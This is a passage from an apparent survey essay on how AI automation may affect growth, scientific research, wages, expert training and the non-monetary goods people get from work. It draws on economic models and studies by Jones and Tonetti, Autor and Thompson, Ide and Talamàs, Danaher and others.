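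They take σ to be below 1, partly because computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could stand in for most other things, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it.

Suppose AI did all the work that makes up a share *s* of GDP, perfectly and for nothing. In their model, GDP would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). With σ at 0.5 this equals the bottleneck formula with *c* at 0. The results for software and for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer, are these:

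| Work that becomes free | Rise in GDP, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

The answer for cognitive work depends heavily on σ, which economists cannot observe directly. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that accountants and programmers do nothing else once their work becomes free. If they moved into nursing or building, GDP would rise by more.

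Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread over time and speed up the research that produces better machines. In the January 2026 version, growth accelerates slowly, and output would be 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than if growth had stayed constant. The March version assumes a lower σ, 0.3 instead of 0.5, and projects income per person in 2060 only 13% above the old trend.

The March version also has a much faster scenario, in which all machines improve as quickly as computers have. Income per person grows by 4.2% a year at the start, by more than 6% in 2030 and by almost 10% in 2040. Income per person becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

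To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. In January they warned that this step was the "weak link" in their results. By ChatGPT's estimates, American business would have had no productivity growth after 1950 if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, stopping would still have eliminated at least 45% of the growth that occurred.

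In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey argues that the two groups disagree largely because economists see weak links as a serious limit on growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, based on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode once machines do the last essential tasks, but they think people will probably keep some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Those who expect capable robots within ten years have good reason to reject the slow scenario, but others can accept it even as AI does more and more office work.

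Weak links may also make the dangers of AI arrive before some of its benefits. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can be very costly because the whole chain depends on it. An AI that is excellent only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before the economy has enough robots to build houses more cheaply.

### Knowledge that others can reuse

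In both formulas, a task's value is what firms pay people to do it. That works reasonably well for drafting a lease, which is worth something to the landlord and the tenant but very little to anyone else. Research is different because any number of people can use a discovery at once without using it up. The process Hall and Héroult found for smelting aluminium was as useful to the hundredth smelter as to the first.

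Suppose an AI does half the work of a scientist who earns $150,000 a year. The wages saved are at most $75,000. But if the scientist's team finishes a drug a year earlier as a result, and the drug spares 1,000 patients a hospital stay costing $10,000, the benefit is $10 million. Most of it goes to people who never paid the scientist. Economists call such benefits knowledge spillovers, a kind of positive externality. They are the best economic reason to think automating some complex work is worth much more than automating clerical work.

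If AI helps people discover things in general, it can raise productivity year after year, whereas a cheaper lease lowers costs only once. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Google economist Mihai Codreanu says that "if AI pushes science, it will also be pushing economic growth". Some of the gain may not appear in GDP. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that extra years of healthy life from AI-assisted medical research could matter more to people than faster growth.

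This argument depends on work producing reusable knowledge, which difficult work doesn't always do. If two companies in a lawsuit both use AI to write longer and better briefs, neither becomes more likely to win. Much of the extra effort cancels out, even though the work is complex.

In science, AI may help individual researchers without benefiting everyone. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify papers that had relied on AI. They found that individual scientists gained influence while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. If everyone uses AI to work on the same popular problems, rivals would have made some of the extra discoveries a few months later anyway.

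### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up research. They combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research.

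In a 45-hour week, saving seven hours would allow about 18% more research, provided that scientists could spend them on whatever was limiting their work. Checking the AI's output may reduce this gain. Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the seven hours do not already account for checking, losing a quarter of them would cut the gain to about 13%.

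Many scientists also have more ideas than they can test. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while roughly a quarter said that it had shrunk. Around 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. If a laboratory can test only ten hypotheses a month, an AI that suggests a hundred will lead to more discoveries only if it also helps the laboratory choose better ones to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) makes a similar point about computer simulations, which still cost money, so scientists have to decide which to run first. A simulation that settles many later questions may deserve priority even if its own result has little value.

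These figures are uncertain because the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI, and because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Google also has a commercial interest in the results, but its researchers had little reason to exaggerate the backlog, so that finding is more credible than the seven-hour figure.

AI has solved open problems in mathematics, where people or programs can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system. James Zou of Stanford, who builds virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that most of the experiments machines can do are in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Weak links may therefore disappear quickly in some sciences and last for decades in others.

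OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. That is a forecast by people who had chosen to use the product, and faster reading and writing will not by itself get a drug through a clinical trial.

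### Why the gain is hard to see in American productivity

If AI were already raising output across the economy, the gains should eventually show up in output per hour. But Brynjolfsson told the Economic Strategy Group that American productivity had barely moved by August 2026.

Steady growth does not show that AI has added nothing, because nobody knows what growth would have been without it. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep up that pace. AI could likewise be making up for other sources of growth that are running out, which would leave the growth rate unchanged.

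The effect may also be too small to detect. The 0.1 points a year that Acemoglu estimated would be lost in the normal variation in quarterly figures. Even the 0.7 points that Aghion and Bunel estimated would take several years to stand out, since productivity also varies with the business cycle, hiring and investment.

Output per hour can rise for reasons that have little to do with how well AI works. Firms may buy more machinery per worker, or they may lay off their least productive staff, which raises the average even if no remaining worker produces more. The figures also leave out some gains, such as better diagnoses and most of the future value of a discovery made this year, and some losses, such as the ten minutes a caller wastes on a bad chatbot.

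Electricity followed the slow course that Brynjolfsson's J-curve describes. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that American factories did not finish switching to electricity until the 1940s, about half a century after the first ones began. Putting electric motors into an old factory helped only a little, and owners gained much more once they had redesigned the building and the work around the motors.

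## What happens to pay when the hardest tasks are automated

The gain in output depends mostly on how much work machines take over and how cheaply they do it. What happens to people's pay also depends on which part of the job the machines take. In *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson illustrate this with two occupations that looked equally easy to computerise in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records of it and worked out prices. Computers took over much of this work in both occupations, but pay and employment then moved in opposite directions:

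| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software automated filing and arithmetic, leaving clerks to find out why two sets of figures disagreed. Fewer people could do that work, and those who could earned more. Stock-control systems and handheld scanners automated tracking and pricing, which had been the hardest part of the inventory clerk's job, and left the counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do the remaining work, so employment grew and pay fell.

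This explanation rests on two assumptions. The first is that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, but not the reverse. The second is that each worker has to do every task in the job that machines do not. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can hold the job. If a job combines weighing parcels with calculating customs duty, only people who can calculate the duty qualify. Once software does the calculation, anyone who can weigh a parcel qualifies.

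In Autor and Thompson's model, every advance in automation raises total output and almost everyone's pay. The exceptions are people whose last expert task has just been automated, and their pay drops at once to the level of jobs that need no training. Automation in this model is therefore never a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The people who lose move into their next job immediately, but earn less because their skill is no longer scarce, so helping them find work faster would not remove the loss.

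Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks' job losses. Their model assumes that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to keep its workers busy. But firms may not have needed more bookkeeping, in which case clerks lost their jobs because demand for their labor fell, rather than because fewer people qualified.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

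To test the idea beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson scored how expert each task is from the words in its official description. Specialists develop terms for things they discuss often and other people seldom mention, such as "elasticity" in economics. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears mainly in one field. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so readers can tell little from it about who is using it. Autor and Thompson took word frequencies from American school and college texts, in which "luminance" is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color", and averaged the scores of the words in each job's description.

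The method doesn't account for what the words mean, so some results are odd. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, although they earn less than half as much. Executives score lower than their pay would suggest, because their job descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans". The scores still correlate fairly well with pay across the 303 American occupations in the study, even among those whose workers have similar education.

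Autor and Thompson then compared government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match tasks by meaning and counted a 1977 task as gone if it had no close match in 2018. File clerks, for example, no longer operated keypunches. When the expertise an occupation required rose by 0.1 standard deviations in a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to similar occupations. (For scale, electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations above proofreaders.) Apart from this effect, occupations that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% higher employment.

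These correlations do not show that automation caused the changes. For a stronger test, they relied on the fact that computers mainly replaced routine tasks, which fell from half of all tasks in 1977 to less than a third in 2018. They calculated how the expertise required in each occupation would have changed if every routine task had vanished. Pay fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. The effect on employment was clear only after they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. These are serious exceptions, because the theory assumes that every job keeps some tasks that only people can do.

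The figures also cannot show what happened to individual workers' pay. Average pay in an occupation can fall because employers pay each worker less, or because less experienced people join at lower pay. Autor and Thompson lacked the data to separate the two, and they call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

### AI that works alone and AI that assists

The same task can be the hardest part of one job and a minor part of another. Autor and Thompson's essay *Beyond Job Displacement* uses basic programming as an example. A senior engineer who hands it to AI spends more time designing systems and will probably earn more. Basic programming was the main skill junior engineers had to offer, so entry-level pay is likely to fall, although more people with little technical training may enter the field if they know what they want to build.

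Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, ask how the effect depends on whether AI can work without a person. In their model, people differ in the share of problems they can solve. Some do the routine work, such as drafting contracts, and when they get stuck, they ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each question takes up the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. If a question takes half as long as a job, and the workers can solve 75% of problems themselves, one solver can support eight workers.

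AI that works alone can do jobs and answer questions, while AI that only assists can answer questions but cannot start a job. The earnings below are calculated from the paper's equations for different cases. They assume that knowledge is spread evenly, from people who can solve nothing unaided to people who can solve everything, and that answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. Earnings of 1 equal the value of one finished job.

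| | Person who can solve no problems | Person who can solve 85% | Person who can solve all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| AI that solves 42.5% and works alone | 0.27 | 1.48 | 2.00 |
| AI that solves 85% and works alone | 0.43 | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| AI that solves 85% and only assists | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

A weaker AI that works alone competes with the least knowledgeable people for routine work. It also draws the best problem solvers away to supervise machines, so the least knowledgeable people get worse help. Ide and Talamàs point to investment banks, where junior analysts have had less contact with senior partners since AI took over some of their tasks. If the AI is good enough to solve the harder problems itself, the least knowledgeable people gain because they can ask it for help.

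The most knowledgeable person earns the most when AI works on its own, because one expert can then supervise many machines. A better AI needs less help, so the expert can oversee more machines but adds less to each, and in this example earns 2.00 whether the AI is weaker or stronger. The person who can solve 85% of problems does very well when AI is much weaker than they are but loses once it catches up, because a firm will not pay them more than it pays for an equally capable machine.

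When AI only assists, the least knowledgeable person's earnings more than double and the top expert's fall. Total output is lower than with AI that works alone, because some computing power sits idle. A regulator who requires a human lawyer to handle every contract would therefore reduce both inequality and total output in this model.

The model assumes that there is always more work available than people and machines can do, so nobody is unemployed. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where there is more computing power than the available work requires, and everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. If AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people lose income. The effects on experts depend much more on how capable AI becomes than on how many of their tasks it can help with, but it is hard to know how capable it will become.

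### Where the next experts come from

Ide and Talamàs treat each person's knowledge as fixed. But in law or medicine, people acquire much of their knowledge by doing simpler expert tasks under supervision. Some of it is tacit, meaning experts cannot write it down fully, so trainees have to learn it by working with them.

Firms have a reason not to pay for such training. If a bank pays to teach an analyst skills that are useful anywhere, a rival can hire the analyst afterwards. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* names this difficulty after the economist Gary Becker and explains that firms get around it by having juniors do work that covers the cost of training them. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. If software reviews the contracts, the firm loses the revenue that made it worthwhile to train the lawyer.

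*Training in the Age of AI*, by Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo, models when training remains profitable. It compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e*, about 2.72, careers are certain to stay at least as profitable as they were before AI. Suppose a trained lawyer produces $700 of work an hour and a novice who barely beats AI produces $200. The ratio is 3.5, so training is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $300 an hour to beat it, the ratio falls to 2.3. Seniors then have less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances could end it altogether. But if AI also raises the trained lawyer's output to $900, the ratio is back up to 3. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race between the two" effects.

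Training can also get worse even if firms hire as many juniors as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings and cannot borrow to fund their training, because a lender could not repossess a skill. All they can offer in exchange for good training is their labour, which becomes less valuable when machines can do the same work.

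Suppose machines take over routine work, and the best partner in a city now needs six trainees for a large case instead of ten. A weaker partner hires the other four. Output rises immediately, because the machines do the routine work more cheaply and the weaker partner can take on more cases. But those four trainees learn from someone less skilled and later pass on what they learned. Good methods spread more slowly, so output grows more slowly. Ide finds that the total income of present and future generations, with later income counting for less, can be lower than if nobody had adopted the machines.

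This example challenges the claim that automating complex work is good and only the speed of adjustment is a problem. Nobody in it is out of work, and the harm falls partly on clients and trainees who come later, so benefits or retraining for displaced workers would not prevent it. Automation can also speed up growth. If software saves the best partner enough supervision time to run two cases at once, twelve trainees learn from them instead of ten. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, but has only anecdotes about where the displaced juniors go. Some graduates seem to be joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

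AI can also teach. Autor and Thompson cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that an AI tool for customer service improved junior agents' performance by helping them master the job sooner. If AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples and apply it while a trainee works, the trainee may depend less on finding a good mentor. But customer service is much quicker to learn than surgery or litigation, and a trainee who asks AI for every answer may learn less. Ide mentions a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI agents replace people's own effort to learn and so erode society's shared knowledge.

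Autor and Thompson also expect other forms of training to replace lost junior jobs if experts remain valuable enough. Simulators for pilots and residencies for doctors can work very well, but somebody has to pay for them. If trainees pay, people without savings or access to loans will find it harder to enter the profession. If governments pay, they have to start the programmes before experts run short. It takes many years to train a surgeon, so a health service that waits for a shortage will stay short for a long time.

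### Cheaper expertise

A fall in the price of expertise hurts experts but helps the people who buy their services. Autor and Thompson's main example is diagnosis. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could do work that only doctors may do now. Their pay might rise and doctors' pay might fall, while rural towns that cannot attract specialists could get good diagnoses from nurses who use AI.

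Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a month at $200 each, and a nurse using AI can offer an equally good consultation for $120. The existing patients save $8,000 a month, but the specialist loses the same amount, so this part is a transfer. If the lower price also brings in 50 people who previously went undiagnosed, their better health is a gain for society. So is the specialist's freed time, if it goes to patients whom the nurse cannot treat. The best argument for cheap expertise is therefore that it could help people who currently get no expert help, such as tenants who sign leases without a lawyer.

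Nurses will only benefit from AI that helps with diagnosis if the rules allow them to diagnose. Where only doctors may do so, a doctor who uses AI can see more patients, but the limited number of doctors may still keep prices high. Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to try to block nurses from diagnosing. The associations may have good reasons in some cases, since a nurse may be less able than a doctor to notice when the AI is wrong.

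Cheap expertise also makes long training less worthwhile. Suppose a student gives up $60,000 a year for eight years to qualify as a specialist, a total of $480,000. If specialists earn $60,000 a year more than the student otherwise would, the student recovers the cost in eight years. If AI cuts that difference to $30,000, it takes sixteen. A student who has not started can choose another career, but a specialist who qualified last year has already given up the income. A slower change would let more of these specialists recover the cost before their pay falls, though it would still hurt some of them.

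### Autor's hope for the middle class

Autor's *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) made the optimistic case that AI could spread expert work to more people. Factories destroyed the value of artisans' skills and later created well-paid work for machinists, typists and bookkeepers. Computers then took over much of that work and made professionals with degrees more valuable. Autor argued that AI could reverse this by helping people with some relevant training make decisions that only doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors make now. He compared air traffic controllers, who earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, with crossing guards, who earned $33,380. Both prevent collisions, but few people can do the controller's job. Autor said his thesis was about what is attainable and was not a forecast.

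The expertise model supports only part of this hope. When more people can do a job, those who enter it from worse-paid work earn more, while those already in it earn less. A nurse who takes on diagnosis may earn more even as diagnosis pays less. But inventory clerks did not become middle class when their numbers grew, because the work left to them needed almost no training. Autor's proposal therefore works best where AI removes the hardest part of a job and the remaining work still takes considerable skill, as in nursing.

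Some evidence fits the proposal. Ide and Talamàs list several studies, including the customer service study, in which AI assistance helped the least skilled people most. But in all of them, AI gave advice and a person did the work. Their model also favours the least knowledgeable in that case, and the studies may be weak evidence about AI that does whole tasks alone.

The evidence on jobs since 2025 is less encouraging. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the data mixed but notes that payroll records show employment falling among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Ide cites other studies with similar results. If AI mainly helped people with basic training do expert work, firms should have become keener to hire juniors. The pattern looks more like what some economists call seniority-biased change, in which AI replaces junior work and makes senior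 judgement more valuable.

These studies compare younger and older workers, so they do not directly test Autor's central idea. A better test would be whether nurse practitioners, paralegals and similar workers take on tasks that doctors and lawyers used to keep, and whether their pay rises when they do. That depends on technology and on licensing rules, which can take years to change. The evidence is not enough to reject Autor's proposal, but it gives little reason to expect this shift without deliberate effort.

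Autor's position has shifted since 2024, when he wrote that tools generally extend the use of expertise rather than replace it. In the later essay, he and Thompson warn that some partnerships between people and AI may be brief. Teams of people and computers were better at chess and Go than either alone, until the computers improved so much that human help no longer improved their play. The same may be happening in customer service. Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

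The remaining reason for optimism is that technology also creates new kinds of expertise. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* argues that new work pays more because few people have the necessary skills yet. It adds that government can encourage such work, as building factories during the Second World War seems to have done for local workers. But the people who get the new jobs are usually not the people who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and that radiologists whom AI outperforms probably won't become AI researchers.

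## What work gives people besides pay

A radiologist who loses a job to AI may lose not only a salary but also a skill to practise, patients to help and colleagues to talk to. Productivity calculations leave this out because they count an hour of work only as a cost. By that accounting, a government that paid the radiologist's old salary for life would more than make up for the lost job, since the radiologist would have the same income and every day free. Sperling assumes the opposite in arguing for full employment, that a job gives people something an equal payment would not.

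### Goods that money cannot buy

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things people get from work apart from wages. Excellence means developing a skill and doing something well with it. Social contribution means doing something useful for society. Community means doing things together with people on fairly free and equal terms. Social recognition means having the regard of others.

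A job can offer some of these goods without the rest. A gravedigger may know that society needs her work but get no company, recognition or sense of mastery from it. Before the 2008 crash, some people in finance had skill, colleagues and status in jobs that did little good or did harm. Automation can likewise take away one good and leave the others. A lawyer who now only checks contracts that software has drafted still helps clients and has colleagues, but may stop getting better at drafting.

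Gheaus and Herzog argue that income cannot make up for losing these goods. If a job ruins someone's clothes, the employer can pay for new ones, but nobody can buy mastery of a craft. Most people have to work for a living, and their jobs leave them little time to find these goods elsewhere. Gheaus and Herzog conclude that an economy is unjust if it keeps people from these goods when it could be organised differently.

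Gheaus and Herzog argue that the worst-paid jobs are often the least attractive in other ways too, because people who badly need a job have little power to bargain. They are answering the objection that the labour market already lets workers trade pay for other benefits, for example by accepting a lower wage at a friendlier firm. If they are right, a displaced worker's old wage is a poor guide to what else that worker has lost.

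The argument also depends on people working long hours and needing to earn. Gheaus and Herzog concede that a basic income or much shorter working hours would significantly weaken the case for providing these goods through paid jobs. Automation that gave everyone money and free time would therefore remove much of their objection to it.

### Work in Catholic teaching

In *Laborem exercens* (1981), an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching), Pope John Paul II distinguished two senses of work. The objective sense is the technology people use and what they do with it, and the subjective sense is the activity of a person who decides and acts. He held that work is "for man" and that its value comes mainly from the person doing it. On this view, a carpenter's work has the same basic dignity as a scientist's.

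John Paul II thought work was good for people despite the toil, and perhaps because of it. He borrowed Thomas Aquinas's term *bonum arduum*, a good that is hard to attain. He held that someone who works changes the world and also becomes, in a sense, "more a human being". In the economic calculations, a machine that removes effort is a gain, but on his view the effort may be part of what does the worker good.

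In his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, Pope John Paul II called technology an ally that makes work easier, faster and more productive. But he thought it could become almost an enemy when it takes away personal satisfaction, creativity and responsibility, or costs many people their jobs. He also worried about the "unemployment of intellectuals", when more people earn degrees while demand for their work falls. He still thought their education worthwhile, but warned that they could end up in the position of the industrial poor.

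*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The pope signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers. John Paul II had also written a letter on work for the ninetieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV's choice of date ties AI to the Church's long concern with how industry affects workers.

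John Paul II based his account on the command in Genesis to "subdue" the earth. This will not persuade people who do not accept the Bible's authority, but they can still believe that people develop through worthwhile effort. John Paul II included running a home and raising children among the kinds of toil he described, so someone without a job could still work in his sense.

### The case against jobs

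In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they enjoy it, and that society should hasten its end. In *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he defines work as activity that people do for an economic reward or in the hope of one. This excludes housework, subsistence farming and most hobbies.

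Danaher's first complaint is that employers have too much power over their staff. They can search bags, change shifts at short notice and track staff outside working hours. The insurer Aetna paid employees a bonus for proving that they slept at least eight hours a night. Staff who cannot afford to leave have to stay on good terms with the boss, even if the boss never abuses this power.

Danaher also objects that companies have outsourced jobs such as payroll and security, which often leaves people on short contracts with few benefits. Finally, work occupies people's thoughts when they are not working, especially those of knowledge workers, who can always read one more paper. His own contract was for 37.5 hours a week, but he felt guilty whenever he was away from his desk.

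Danaher calls these problems structural because the result is bad for most workers even though each employer and worker acts reasonably. Changing jobs doesn't let a person escape the system. Losing a job might not end domination either, because someone who lives on a public income depends on a government that can cut it. Danaher accepts that such a power makes people less free even if it is never used.

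In his reply to Gheaus and Herzog, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he agrees that the four goods matter and that income alone cannot replace them. But he argues that they come from activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. He writes an unpaid blog because it helps him improve as a thinker and writer, and his friends find the same goods in sports and other hobbies. Paid jobs seem the natural place for these goods mainly because people have to spend so much of their lives at work.

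Danaher defends automating paid work but is less confident about automation elsewhere. In his book he warns that it can undermine human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of well-being. One response he considers is that people could merge with machines to keep up with them. He prefers a second, in which people would pursue their goals in virtual worlds, where it would not matter that a machine outside could do better.

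### Expert work after machines do it better

Expert jobs probably offer more chances to achieve excellence than most. Gheaus and Herzog cite Hackman and Oldham's well-known psychological model, in which people are more satisfied and motivated when they use a variety of skills, finish a whole piece of work and get feedback on it. A lawyer who negotiates a merger from start to finish has all three, which are mostly missing from data entry.

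The other goods depend less on training. Collecting rubbish contributes more to society than many highly skilled jobs, and factory workers making cheap ornaments may have a closer community than the managers above them. Pleasant jobs need not be complex either. *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time* (Mas and Pallais, 2019) reports that telephone interviewers rank at the 71st percentile of American occupations for job satisfaction, while data-entry workers rank at the 10th. The loss specific to automating complex work is therefore mainly the loss of excellence and of the recognition that comes from being good at something difficult.

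AI can also change these goods for experts who keep their jobs. At a law firm where software finds precedents and lawyers still shape the deals, lawyers have more time for the work that takes judgement. If software at another firm writes whole contracts and lawyers approve them, the job has less variety, and lawyers no longer finish anything of their own. Under Hackman and Oldham's model, satisfaction should rise at the first firm and fall at the second, even if both produce the same number of contracts.

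People could still do some expert work unpaid once machines do it better. Chess players still study openings and meet at clubs, although computers beat all of them. Gheaus and Herzog define excellence by a person's relation to the activity, not by how the result compares with anyone else's, so a better machine does not make a player's skill worthless. A historian with a decent income could likewise keep writing history.

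Social contribution is harder to keep. A tenant who can get an excellent lease free from a machine has no use for one that a retired lawyer drafted for pleasure. *Good Work*, a philosophical paper on social contribution, argues that most people who seek self-realisation in work also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If that is right, a hobby that helps nobody will not replace a profession, however skilled the person becomes.

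In *Recognition, Craft, and the Elusiveness of 'Good Work'*, Sinnicks and Reeves criticise theories that base the value of work on the esteem people earn by contributing, because such theories overlook the quality of the activity itself. A retired lawyer's careful drafting of leases as a hobby could be worthwhile on this view even if no tenant ever signed one, though the lawyer may still miss being needed.

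Some expert work cannot become a hobby. A surgeon needs patients, and few patients would choose a surgeon who is slower and less accurate than a machine so that the surgeon could enjoy operating. People would be less likely to spend eight years learning surgery if they expected never to use it. A displaced surgeon could still help people by sitting with anxious patients or running a youth club, but that would be a different kind of contribution. Danaher's answer to Gheaus and Herzog therefore works best for fields such as history and mathematics, where people can work alone and at leisure.

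### Unemployment, retirement and lottery prizes

If people missed only their wages when they lost a job, unemployment would hurt them no more than an equal cut in income. Researchers can test this by following unemployed people into retirement. These people have no job before or after they retire, so a change in how they feel cannot come from losing or regaining the work itself.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) compared people's life satisfaction before and after retirement, using German survey data from 1984 to 2009. On average, employed people were as satisfied after retiring as before, while long-term unemployed people became considerably more satisfied. Moving from unemployment to retirement raised satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the increase that newlyweds report, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the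 unemployed retire?* (2014). In a column for VoxEU, the researchers wrote that retirement returned unemployed people's satisfaction to its level before their last spell of unemployment.

Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to a social norm. People expect healthy adults of working age to have a job, but not pensioners, so unemployed people who retire stop falling short of what others expect. The gain was even larger for people who retired because of circumstances outside their control, which suggests that retirement caused it. It was also larger for men than for women, which Hetschko and colleagues take as a sign that the norm matters.

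The findings support Danaher in one respect. If paid work provided goods that people could not find elsewhere, employed people should become less satisfied when they retire, and on average they did not. But retirees have usually had a career, expected it to end and receive a pension. A radiologist who loses their profession at 35 has none of these advantages and may spend thirty years being asked what they do for a living. The social pressure to work may ease if fewer people have jobs, though Keynes had good reason to expect such habits to change slowly.

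The size of the harm also depends on how well-being is measured. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021), in *Happiness, Work, and Identity*, report that unemployment lowers life satisfaction but leaves people's day-to-day feelings mostly unaffected. A displaced lawyer might have a pleasant day and still think that life is going badly. Much of the harm will therefore seem small to someone who thinks only pleasant and unpleasant feelings matter, but not to someone who cares about how people judge their own lives.

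*Long–Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well–Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared people who had won large lottery prizes with similar people who had not. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign that the effect was fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, and the gain in satisfaction seemed to come largely from people feeling better about their finances. Generous payments to displaced workers could therefore do lasting good. But winning a lottery does not put people out of work, so we cannot tell from this study whether a payment makes up for losing a job.

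In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who cannot legally work there, to three groups. One group received paid surveying work and another received money without work. The work improved psychological well-being, mainly among men, but money alone did not, although the weekly payment was more than twice recipients' savings. Of those given work, 66% were willing to do it for free.

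That last figure fits Danaher's argument that the benefit comes from activity, since most of these people valued the work even without pay. But the refugees already had plenty of free time, and it had not given them the same benefit. They needed someone to organise a useful task. This problem may be smaller in rich countries than the trial suggests, because a lawyer who loses their job to automation can move around freely, join a choir or volunteer at an advice centre, while the refugees had few such choices.

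### The value of an hour off

People who lose their jobs also gain time, and Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais measured what that time is worth to them. In 2017 they advertised real telephone-interviewing and data-entry jobs in 80 American metropolitan areas. Each applicant chose between two versions of a one-month, work-from-home job that differed only in pay and weekly hours, with one version five hours a week longer. Applicants knew that their choice would not affect their chances of being hired, and that anyone hired would get the version they had picked.

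The researchers varied the pay at random. For example, an applicant might choose between 25 hours at $18 an hour and 30 hours at $15. Both pay $450 a week, so anyone who chose the longer job would be giving away five hours for nothing. Other applicants could earn up to $28 for each of the five extra hours, or up to $35 if those hours came on top of a 40-hour week. By seeing how many people accepted at each rate, Mas and Pallais estimated the average value of those hours to the applicant. These are the results for unemployed applicants:

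| Increase in weekly hours | Average value of each extra hour |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | $4.80 |
| 10 to 15 | $5.27 |
| 15 to 20 | $7.00 |
| 20 to 25 | $8.95 |
| 25 to 30 | $7.97 |
| 30 to 35 | $14.68 |
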